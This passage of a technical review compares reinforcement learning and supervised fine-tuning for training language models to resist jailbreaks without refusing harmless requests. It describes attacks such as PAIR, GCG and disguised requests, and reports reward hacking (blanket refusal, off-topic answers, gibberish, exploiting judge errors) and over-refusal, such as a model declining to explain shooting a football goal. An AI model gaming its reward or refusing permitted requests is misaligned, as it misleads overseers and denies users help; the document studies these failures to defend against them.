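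The controlled comparison also found a small loss of safety on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. OpenAI attributes this loss mostly to less serious failures, which a reward that tolerates mild violations could produce. Among biology answers judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

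### Scores and comparisons

A helpfulness score of 0.5 is harder to check than a yes-or-no label. One alternative is to ask the judge which of two answers is better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which uses these comparisons and trains an attacker and a defender as separate models. The judge picks the answer that complies more fully with a harmless request, or the one that better deflects a harmful request by giving safe information on a closely related subject. Advice on bag security would therefore beat a bare refusal to explain theft.

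A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects such comparisons to scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y)-R(y'))}}$$

$R$ is the implied score of each answer. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so the judge can be stricter about some topics than others without changing these percentages.

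GRPO also compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so that can't be pairwise judging's main advantage over it. A judge that took two points off every answer about theft would change nothing in either method. The more likely reason pairwise judging helps is that small differences are easier to see when two answers are side by side. Paulus and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models better at choosing between answers than at giving accurate scores.

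To test the difference directly, they also ran a version of AdvGame in which the judge scored the two answers separately and the higher score won, keeping the training algorithm the same. With the Qwen2.5-7B model, separate scoring raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench, from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 20.7% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks shared online. The model also did worse on a general test of answer quality.

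This is a clean comparison, but it covers one model and one judge, and a better judge could narrow the gap. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used separate scores from GPT-4.1, a much stronger judge, with detailed written criteria. Its version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained against an attacker of the same size, had an ASR of 8.1% on HarmBench and 2.0% on WildGuardTest, not far from AdvGame's 4.7% and 1.2%. But it did much worse on WildJailbreak and DAN, at 31.7% and 25.7%. The two projects also differed in their attackers, training algorithms and test judges, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

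Comparing answers in pairs also has drawbacks. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgments, while scoring each answer separately takes eight. A pairwise judge also has to pick a winner when both answers are harmful, so training can favour a harmful answer because the other was worse.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can reward the two parts differently. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that the reasoning of safety-trained models often just confirms a decision to refuse. They reward the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, as long as the final answer is safe. They hope that a model that works through the harmful interpretation of a request will better recognise when a harmless one makes more sense.

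OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic content classifier, gives both parts a harm score $m$ between 0 and 1. On harmful prompts, the rewards for the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}}=\min\big(m(z),\,0.3\big)\qquad r_{\text{answer}}=1-m(y)$$

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning increasingly extreme. On harmless prompts, two other models score the answer for helpfulness and for not refusing.

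Kim and Kumar first added the reasoning reward to the answer reward and applied the total to the whole text. The answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. When they stopped updating the model on answers that were already as safe as possible, the reasoning instead became less harmful during training. Training became stable when they applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens.

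The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety (resisting two kinds of automated attack) and compliance (answering harmless prompts that look harmful). The score was 0.892 with a reward for the answer alone and 0.910 with the two rewards added together. TARS, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model that the same research group trained with RL, scored 0.909.

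The combined score is the quadratic mean of the safety rate $S$ and the compliance rate $C$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2+C^2}{2}}$$

This is a strange way to measure a trade-off, because it favours lopsided results. A model that refused everything would have $S=1$ and $C=0$ and score 0.71, the same as a model with 71% on both. An increase of 0.02 to 0.04 is encouraging, but it could reflect either an improvement in both safety and compliance or a change in the balance between them.

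SEAR also did better when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text written by another model. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, its answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its answers. The Moderation API produced both these scores and the training reward, so the test could miss harmful answers that this classifier overlooks. The method also carries a practical risk because it deliberately produces harmful text that developers must keep hidden from users.

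### How models exploit the reward

RL pushes a model toward whatever earns a high score, including answers that nobody wants. Refusing everything is the best-known exploit, but others are harder to spot because the model doesn't refuse.

**Empty or irrelevant answers.** Under the two-part reward, an off-topic reply to the traveller's question would earn the full 2 points if the judge labelled it safe and not a refusal. A model that gave such replies to every request would earn $2(1-p)$ on average. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, that average is 1, the same as for refusing everything. Some other rewards also favour off-topic answers to harmful requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender 1 minus the attack's success score, and an attack succeeds only if the answer is on topic, so a defender that changes the subject earns the full reward.

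A model using this exploit would score well on both safety and false refusals but poorly on tests of ordinary helpfulness. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-14B with RL on fixed attacks. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 36.9% to 22.5%. Adding supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers brought it back to 35.5%. The drop shows that the reward didn't preserve answer quality, though it doesn't mean the answers were irrelevant.

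The direct remedy is to score relevance and helpfulness. Mu and colleagues included a statement to identify replies that don't follow logically from the conversation, and Bullwinkel and colleagues scored how well answers to harmless requests matched what the user asked. A simple length check is enough to catch empty answers.

If an attacker model's reward is simply the opposite of the defender's, Paulus and colleagues argue, the attacker can exploit it by finding prompts that make the defender produce gibberish. Gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer, so the defender gets a low reward and the attacker gets a high one without eliciting anything harmful. Developers could detect this by reading the successful attacks or by checking for answers to which an ordinary language model assigns very low probability.

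AdvGame addresses gibberish by rewarding the attacker for getting a compliant answer to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one, and nonsense counts as neither. The KL penalty also helps by keeping both models' output close to readable text. Paulus and colleagues present the reward change as a design choice and don't report how often gibberish appeared without it.

If the judge is less reliable in some languages, training may lead the model to answer English requests in one of them. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the answer are outside the Latin alphabet. They describe this as a safeguard and don't report how often it was needed.

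The check is easy to run but crude. It would miss a switch from English to French and penalise a correct answer to an English request for a Japanese translation. Comparing the answer's language with the one the user asked for would avoid both problems, but it requires a language detector.

**Learning the judge's mistakes.** The most general exploit is to write answers that a particular judge wrongly approves of. The reward then keeps rising while results from other judges stay flat or get worse. In AdvGame, the version with separate scores appeared to do better than the pairwise version on training rewards, but it was less safe in the final tests. The two sets of rewards came from different judging methods and were not directly comparable, so a developer who trusted them would have picked the less safe model.

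The remedy is to test with a judge that played no part in training. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with Qwen3Guard as the judge and then tested it with WildGuard. Its ASR on disguised requests from WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 86.4% before training and 48.9% when WildGuard was also the training judge. The improvement therefore did not come only from fitting one classifier. Training with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard improved 8 of 11 measures, but the model answered slightly fewer harmless requests on both tests that measured this.

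## Rewarding the model's own answers compared with copying given ones

Experiments that compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on the same prompts, such as disguised harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, mostly favour RL, though sometimes only slightly. But RL adds both a reward and training on the model's own answers, and results from 2026 suggest that the latter may account for much of the gain.

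### One step of GRPO

Several of these experiments use GRPO. Given the disguised request for theft instructions, the model might write four answers. Two refuse, one offers advice on keeping a bag secure without refusing, and one gives the instructions. The two-part reward, with one point for each part, gives them scores of 2, 2, 0 and −2.

GRPO converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how the answer compares with the others in its group:

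$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean here is 0.5. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2+1.5^2+0.5^2+2.5^2}{4}}\approx 1.66$$

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0.90 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0.90 |
| Advice on bag security, no refusal | 0 | −0.30 |
| Theft instructions | −2 | −1.51 |

In simplified form, the training step then changes the parameters to increase

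$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

This makes the two refusals more likely and the theft instructions much less likely. A full implementation also applies the KL penalty and limits how far one step can move the model. SFT on a single demonstration $y$ increases only $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, always with a weight of 1.

An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. The advice on bag security becomes less likely here because two refusals scored higher. If the other three answers had all been theft instructions, the same advice would have had an advantage of 1.73 and become more likely.

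### Why equal scores teach nothing

If all four answers are refusals, they all score 2, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model also learns nothing if all four answers are theft instructions, even though every answer is a failure.

RL therefore needs prompts that the model handles safely on some tries and not on others. Suppose it gives a harmful answer with probability $h$, and the judge only separates harmful answers from safe ones. A group of $G$ answers contains both kinds with probability

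$$1-h^G-(1-h)^G$$

With eight answers, that is 99% when $h$ is 50%, 57% when $h$ is 10%, and 8% when $h$ is 1%.

Adversarial prompts and rewards work best together because plain requests rarely produce answers with different rewards. After ordinary refusal training, a model refuses almost every plain request, so the answers in almost every group get the same reward. Disguised requests and harmless look-alikes produce mixed groups more often, but many of their groups still tie. More than half of the disguised prompts that Gupta and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B-Instruct never produced a harmful answer in 64 tries, and 39% of the easier half of their usable prompts produced exactly one. If one in 64 is the true rate for such a prompt, a group of eight answers would include a harmful one only 12% of the time.

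*CHASE* (2026), which uses RL to defend models against automated attacks, calls this the GRPO variance problem. To address it, the paper samples many answers from the model after GRPO and runs SFT on the best refusals. If none of the answers to a prompt is a refusal, another model supplies one.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when scores are nearly equal. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96 produce the same advantages as 2, 2, 0 and −2. A judge's trivial preferences among four good answers can therefore change the model as much as the difference between a refusal and a set of theft instructions.

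### TARS: the same prompts, four kinds of training

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most detailed comparisons of SFT and RL on fixed prompts. Their RL method, TARS, trains a model to reason in writing about a request before it answers. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions but had no training in written reasoning.

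The model first went through a light round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote four answers with reasoning to each of 1,000 harmful prompts. Removing the empty answers left about 3,600 examples. The answers didn't have to be perfectly safe, because this stage was only meant to teach the smaller model the format and some ways of reasoning about harm.

The main stage used 2,000 prompts. The harmful ones came from WildJailbreak, another safety dataset and an automated search for attacks that worked on the model after its light SFT. Half of the harmless ones were ordinary requests, and half resembled harmful ones. Kim and colleagues repeated the training with five mixtures, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the prompts were harmful.

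On harmful prompts, an answer received the full reward of 1 if OpenAI's Moderation API gave it a harm score below 0.1 in every category. Otherwise, the reward was 1 minus the highest harm score. Since all clearly safe answers received the same reward, tiny differences in their harm scores couldn't produce misleading advantages. A general-purpose reward model scored answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. Any answer with badly formatted reasoning received 0.

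The researchers then trained other versions on the same prompts with a similar amount of computation:

| Method | Training answers | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| TARS | Eight per prompt, written by the model during training and scored | Yes |
| RL without reasoning | Eight per prompt, written by the model during training and scored | No |
| SFT | Eight per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, all copied | Yes |
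| DPO | Eight per prompt, ranked and made into four pairs | Yes |

DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. It relies on the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, $\pi_\star\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

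A model's own probabilities can thus stand in for a reward. DPO puts them into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the model to predict that the better answer $y^+$ beats the worse answer $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

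DPO makes bad answers less likely, as RL does, but it trains on answers collected in advance, as SFT does. *InvThink* (2025), which trains models to reason about possible harms, argues that GRPO gives a denser signal than DPO because it compares several answers at once instead of two.

### What TARS found

The tests combined 400 harmful requests from HarmBench with four automated attacks and measured false refusals on XSTest. TARS gave the best combinations of safety and helpfulness. Averaged over the attacks, RL without reasoning also beat SFT with reasoning, so the gain over SFT didn't depend on teaching the model to reason.

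With RL, raising the share of harmful prompts in the training mixture made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The same change barely improved safety under SFT or DPO.

TARS was the safest method under both attacks, but the ranking of SFT and RL without reasoning depended on the attack. RL without reasoning was safer than SFT under PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. SFT was the safer of the two under GCG, in which an algorithm with access to the target's internals searches for text to add to the request.

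The scoring may explain part of the GCG result. Kim and colleagues aimed this attack at the place where the reasoning should begin. A reasoning model sometimes wrote harmful text there, closed the reasoning section and then gave a safe answer. The scoring covered only the text after the reasoning, so these responses counted as safe. For a model without a reasoning section, it covered everything the model wrote, including any harmful text at the start.

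For the versions trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the researchers also counted how often the reasoning section was properly closed and how often the answer was then safe. The table gives both as percentages.

| Attack | Reasoning intact: TARS | Reasoning intact: SFT | Safe when intact: TARS | Safe when intact: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 82.7 |
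| PAIR | 99.9 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 73.0 |

Under PAIR, the attack success rate (ASR) with intact reasoning was 5.5% for TARS and 27% for SFT, a large difference for two models trained on the same prompts. The GCG results are harder to compare because the attack broke TARS's reasoning far more often. But TARS was also safer when the reasoning was broken (83.8%, compared with 78.9% for SFT), so excluding those cases didn't create its advantage.

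The SFT version is the weakest part of the comparison. It was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which weren't all chosen for safety. Kim and colleagues checked whether this mattered by sampling 16 answers per prompt and keeping the eight that scored best under TARS's own reward, but SFT still did worse than TARS. The effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is less settled. The main SFT version used a rate ten times that of the light SFT stage, and the extra checks used rates at least three times that of the light stage. The researchers observed that SFT overfitted easily and that its results depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of answers, so a lower rate might have improved them.

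### Harmful prompts alone, and a heavy start

In early runs, Kim and colleagues rewarded the model only for safe answers to harmful prompts. The reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one version produced reasoning about possible injuries and then declined to explain. In the most extreme case, some of the SFT examples had empty reasoning, and RL made this more common until the model skipped its reasoning and gave a stock refusal.

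This happened because a refusal always earned the maximum reward on harmful prompts, and no harmless prompt led to a penalty for refusing. Once every answer in a group was a refusal, the scores tied, so the reward gave the model no signal to refuse less. SFT on harmful prompts alone can fail in the same way. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the model came to refuse every harmless part left over from a harmful request.

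Adding harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward fixed the problem, and the model's reasoning grew longer as the share of harmless prompts rose. Scoring answers to harmful prompts for helpfulness worked about as well but offered a narrower range of trade-offs. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful to the ordinary harmless ones reduced false refusals without making the model less safe.

A heavier SFT stage before RL, with about three times the learning rate and twice as many passes through the data, taught the model to reason about safety more confidently. But after RL, the model offered a narrower and less favourable range of trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers, especially to harmless prompts. Judging from the GRPO formula, variety may matter because similar answers tend to get similar scores.

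A strong SFT stage can also leave RL with little to improve except speed or brevity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports this for an agent that handles medication refill requests. SFT taught the agent to ask more safety questions, which lowered its overall score from 0.386 to 0.318 because it investigated routine cases too much. GRPO raised the overall score to 0.431, mostly by cutting questions, but weakened the behaviour that SFT was supposed to protect. The agent's score on high-risk cases fell to 0.032, compared with 0.151 before any training.

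### A second comparison on larger models

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both methods used the prompts from STAR-1. In SFT, the models learned to copy STAR-1's answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1. In RL, the models wrote their own answers, a general-purpose reward model scored them, and the training algorithm was REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO.

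They measured safety with AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers another reward model scores from 0 to 1, and with AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 risk categories. Higher scores are better in every column of the table. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Science | Mathematics |
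|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| With SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| With RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| With SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| With RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL was safer in all four comparisons, but the differences were modest. The choice of demonstrations mattered more. SFT on another safety set, SafeChain, left the first model's AttaQ score at 0.37 and cut the second model's from 0.73 to 0.49. Switching to RL could therefore help a lot when a developer's demonstrations are poor but only a little when they are good.

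Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test targeted attacks, so their study can't confirm the large difference under PAIR attacks reported in TARS. Their safety tests also included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. AIR-Bench counts refusals as successes, so some of RL's lead there could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

One side result suggests a different explanation for RL's advantage. SFT on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek-derived model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite was safer to begin with, but the DeepSeek-derived model overtook it, so Granite still had room to improve. The STAR-1 answers were also less predictable to Granite. Copying may work poorly when the given answers are unlike what the model would write, a problem RL avoids by using the model's own answers.

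### Whether RL changes how refusal works

If models trained with RL and SFT refuse through different internal processes, that might explain why they fail under different attacks. The direct evidence for such a difference is so far suggestive at best.

Kim and colleagues compared how their models represented GCG attacks and harmless XSTest prompts just before answering. They reduced the activations to two dimensions and measured the gap between the two groups. The gap was widest for the model trained with TARS. Training the model to reason had apparently changed how it represented the request, even before it wrote any reasoning. However, the dimension reduction method doesn't reliably preserve distances. GCG attacks also contain odd strings of text, so the gap could partly reflect those strings rather than the harmfulness of the requests.

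Jia and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where written reasoning may change course. They used entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. They fed each model the same text to make the comparison fair.

| Text | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
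| Mathematics | 3.12 | 2.73 | 3.00 |

Both methods made the model more certain when handling unsafe requests. SFT also made it noticeably more certain in mathematics, where exploring alternatives is useful, while RL changed its certainty there less. This fits the idea that RL changes only the behaviour that earns the reward, although it doesn't show which parts of the model produce a refusal.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* identifies parts of the model that affect refusal, but it leaves out RL that samples new answers because the changing data would have confounded the comparison. The researchers trained three base models on answers fixed in advance, using ordinary SFT, SFT on refusals that include reasoning, and ORPO, which copies good answers while lowering the odds of bad ones. They then swapped internal activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal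 most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary SFT. A different type of component had the largest effect after SFT with reasoning, and the effect was spread over several components after ORPO.

The training objective can therefore change how a model refuses, but this is not evidence that RL and SFT differ in that way. The same experiment does suggest that showing a model what not to write can help, even when none of the training answers are its own. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the ASR after ORPO was 22% for Llama, 3% for Gemma and 19% for Qwen, compared with 48%, 44% and 35% after ordinary SFT. ORPO also caused fewer false refusals on XSTest in all three models. However, its training data covered a different number of prompts, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. The benefit also isn't guaranteed, since the DPO version in the TARS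 study learned from bad answers too and did poorly.

### Own answers without a reward

RL and SFT are closer than they look. Suppose a safe answer earns 1, a harmful answer earns 0, and there is no comparison with a group average. The average RL update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=s\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ is safe}\big]$$

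where $s$ is the probability of a safe answer. The right-hand side is an SFT update on the model's own safe answers, scaled by how common they are. In this simple case, the reward only selects which answers the model copies. GRPO goes further by pushing worse answers down, and it keeps replacing old answers with new ones as the model changes.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, tested how well copying works when the model writes the answers itself. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, had the model answer, and kept the answers that Llama Guard 3 judged safe. They then used SFT to train the model on these answers without the instruction. For harmless prompts, they used the model's ordinary answers. The table compares this method with others on Qwen3-0.6B. The safety score averages the harmful-answer rates on three tests and the false refusal rate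 on XSTest, so lower is better. The hours include the time spent generating answers.

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 45.3 | 39.9 | |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| The same, with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

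SFT on the model's own answers was safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers did far worse and hurt reasoning. These results are the best direct evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the reward.

The comparison has an important flaw, though. Only the SFT version used the instruction to refuse, which gave it a supply of safe answers. Without that instruction, GRPO had no safe answers to reward on a prompt where this small model almost always complied. An RL version with the same instruction might have done much better.

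In these tests, SFT made Qwen3-8B safer only with the instruction, which lowered the safety score from 19.6 to 4.5 (lower is safer). Without it, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept a prompt only if all five were safe, and the score rose slightly to 21.3. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the prompts that the model needs to learn from, so the result doesn't show that a gentler filter would also fail.

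### On-policy self-distillation

The last method in the table trains the model on answers it has just generated, without scoring them. It is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match the probabilities of another, called the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model itself. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to safety in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* and called it OPSA.

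The model first answers a prompt $x$ in its usual way. The teacher sees the same prompt with an extra instruction $c$, which asks for caution on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones. At each position in the answer, training brings the model's probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's. In simplified form, it reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

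Suppose the model begins its answer to the theft request with "Sure, here". The teacher, which has the warning, gives that opening a low probability and "I can't" a higher one. The model gets a correction at that token, whereas GRPO would give one score to the whole answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses this approach against adversarial prompts, explains that sampling determines which partial answers get feedback, while the KL term determines how the model should change at those points.

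The method depends on a good instruction. Fu and colleagues tried 30 instructions and measured how often each one turned a harmful answer from the frozen model into a safe one. In a test of three instructions on three models, the instructions with higher success rates produced safer models. The method therefore still uses a safety judge, but only to choose the instruction.

The researchers compared OPSA with their own version of Lee and colleagues' SFT on five models, using the same source of prompts. On average, OPSA scored 4 percentage points higher than SFT on combined safety, where higher is better, and 3 points higher on reasoning accuracy. The largest safety gain was 8.9 points, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the gain on Qwen3-8B was only 0.3 points.

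Despite these averages, OPSA did worse than SFT in some cases. After OPSA, Qwen3-1.7B became safer but refused 20.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 7.6% after SFT. OPSA was much better when an attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer, which makes sense because it corrects the model most strongly near the start of its answer. Against PAIR, it did worse than SFT on three of the five models, including Qwen3-8B, where the ASR was 12.8% for OPSA and 8.6% for SFT.

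The gain also doesn't come from fresh answers alone, because OPSA had three other features that the SFT version lacked. It learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, used a carefully selected instruction, and had a second instruction for harmless prompts. The study didn't include an RL version, so it shows that training without a reward for each answer can work well, but not that it works better than RL.

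### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Research outside safety has come closer to separating these factors. *RL's Razor* (2025) studied why RL makes a model forget less of what it already knew. It compared training on the model's own answers with training on outside answers, both with and without a penalty for wrong ones. Training on the model's own answers reduced forgetting with or without the penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about forgetting. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) went further by comparing fresh answers with fixed ones from the same model, selected in the same way, and found that the fresh answers worked better.

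This probably explains much of why RL preserves reasoning ability. It is much less clear whether it also explains resistance to attacks, because a model can keep all its old skills and still comply with a disguised harmful request. Training on the model's own answers doesn't prevent false refusals, as Gupta and colleagues' SFT models showed.

A safety experiment could use five versions of the same model:

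| Training | Source of answers | When collected | Bad answers pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Another model | Before training | No |
| DPO | Another model | Before training | Yes |
| SFT | The model itself | Before training | No |
| Repeated SFT | The model itself | At every step | No |
| GRPO | The model itself | At every step | Yes |

Comparing the two versions that use SFT on fixed answers would show the effect of where the answers come from. Comparing SFT on the model's own fixed answers with repeated SFT would show the effect of generating new answers during training. Repeated SFT and GRPO would differ mainly in whether training discourages bad answers, though they would also need to weight rare answers the same way. DPO would test whether bad answers from another source help, but the result would be harder to interpret because DPO also changes the loss.

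All five versions should start from the same model and use the same adversarial prompts, look-alikes and judge for selecting or scoring answers. If one version that writes its own answers gets an instruction to refuse, the others should get it too. The researchers would need to tune the learning rate separately for each version, then test the trained models on PAIR attacks and disguised look-alikes, with a judge not used in training. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) offers a model for the most important comparison, GRPO against SFT on selected samples, with a plan registered in advance and separate results for each random seed.

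If repeated SFT matched GRPO, the reward would be useful mainly for selecting which answers to copy, and developers could replace RL with a simpler method. If the model trained with GRPO resisted more attacks without refusing more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, then penalising the model's own bad answers would improve on copying good ones alone.

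## Training one model to attack and defend

The comparisons of copying and rewarding kept the same training prompts even as the model learned to handle them. An adapting attacker changes the prompts as the model improves. Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model both to rewrite requests so that they get past its own safety training and to answer them. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, all five models trained this way had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the same models after RL on fixed prompts. The advantage was much smaller on some other attacks, and part of it may come from training on disguised requests rather than from adapting them as the model improves.

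In a talk on the project, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) explains why adapting the defender should help. An attacker trained against a frozen model finds a few exploits that work and keeps repeating them, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did with the word "invisible". If the defender learns to resist an exploit soon after the attacker finds it, the exploit no longer earns reward, and the attacker has to look for another.

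*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) had already used a game in which both attackers and defender learn, with a population of attackers. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also has one model play both sides, which needs less memory than using separate models.

### One round of the game

Each round starts from a seed, a plainly worded request from WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful and half are harmless. Suppose the seed is the request for help stealing wallets.

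The model first plays the attacker, with instructions to rewrite the seed so that it is more likely to draw a harmful answer but still asks for the same thing. The result might be the disguised request, which presents the theft as fiction. The same model then plays the defender and answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's instructions. WildGuard labels the exchange, and the two-part reward turns the labels into a score for the defender. Apart from some small bonuses, the game is zero-sum, so the attacker loses whatever the defender gains.

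One training step then updates the shared parameters on the outputs of both roles. The algorithm is REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that Jia and colleagues also used. It compares each output with others from the same training batch, and Liu and colleagues found it important to compare each role's outputs separately. For example, if the defender's answers average 1.5 points and the attacker's rewrites average −1.5, a rewrite that scores 0 is unusually good and should become more likely. If it were compared with a common average of 0, it would not be reinforced.

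Only half of the seeds go through the attacker, and the rest reach the defender unchanged so that it also trains on plain requests. The SFT experiments on WildJailbreak suggest this precaution is sensible.

### Harmless seeds and preserved intent

Harmless seeds stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites a harmless seed, such as the traveller's question about pickpockets, to look like an attack, perhaps by adding role play, and scores if the defender refuses.

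This lets an attacker that does better with one kind of request turn every seed into that kind, for example by making harmless seeds harmful. The defender would then no longer train on a balanced mix and could drift back toward refusing everything. Liu and colleagues therefore give the attacker a bonus when the judge's label for the rewritten request matches the seed's label, and a penalty when it doesn't.

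The bonus doesn't force the attacker to keep the seed's intent. When an attacker was trained alone against a frozen defender, the share of its rewrites that did so fell to about 60%.

If the judge mislabels a rewrite of a harmful seed as harmless, the attacker loses the bonus. This stops the attacker from winning by fooling the judge, but it also discourages disguises that the judge can't see through, which are among the ones the defender most needs to train on.

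### Private reasoning and added demonstrations

Both roles write out their reasoning before their output and earn a small reward for keeping the two separate. The other role and the judge see only the output, so the attacker can plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan.

To preserve answer quality, Liu and colleagues usually added supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 30,000 harmless prompts. The starting model answered each prompt and then, given the prompt and its answer, wrote reasoning that could have led to that answer. Filtering for harmful content and mistaken refusals removed fewer than 3% of the examples. Each training step combined the SFT and RL updates. These demonstrations teach ordinary helpfulness, unlike a set of example refusals.

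### What the theorem guarantees

Self-RedTeam comes with a mathematical guarantee, which concerns the point where neither side can improve any further. Let $\pi_A$ be the attacker's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it sends each prompt $x$, and let $\pi_D$ be the defender's. The defender's average reward is

$$V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

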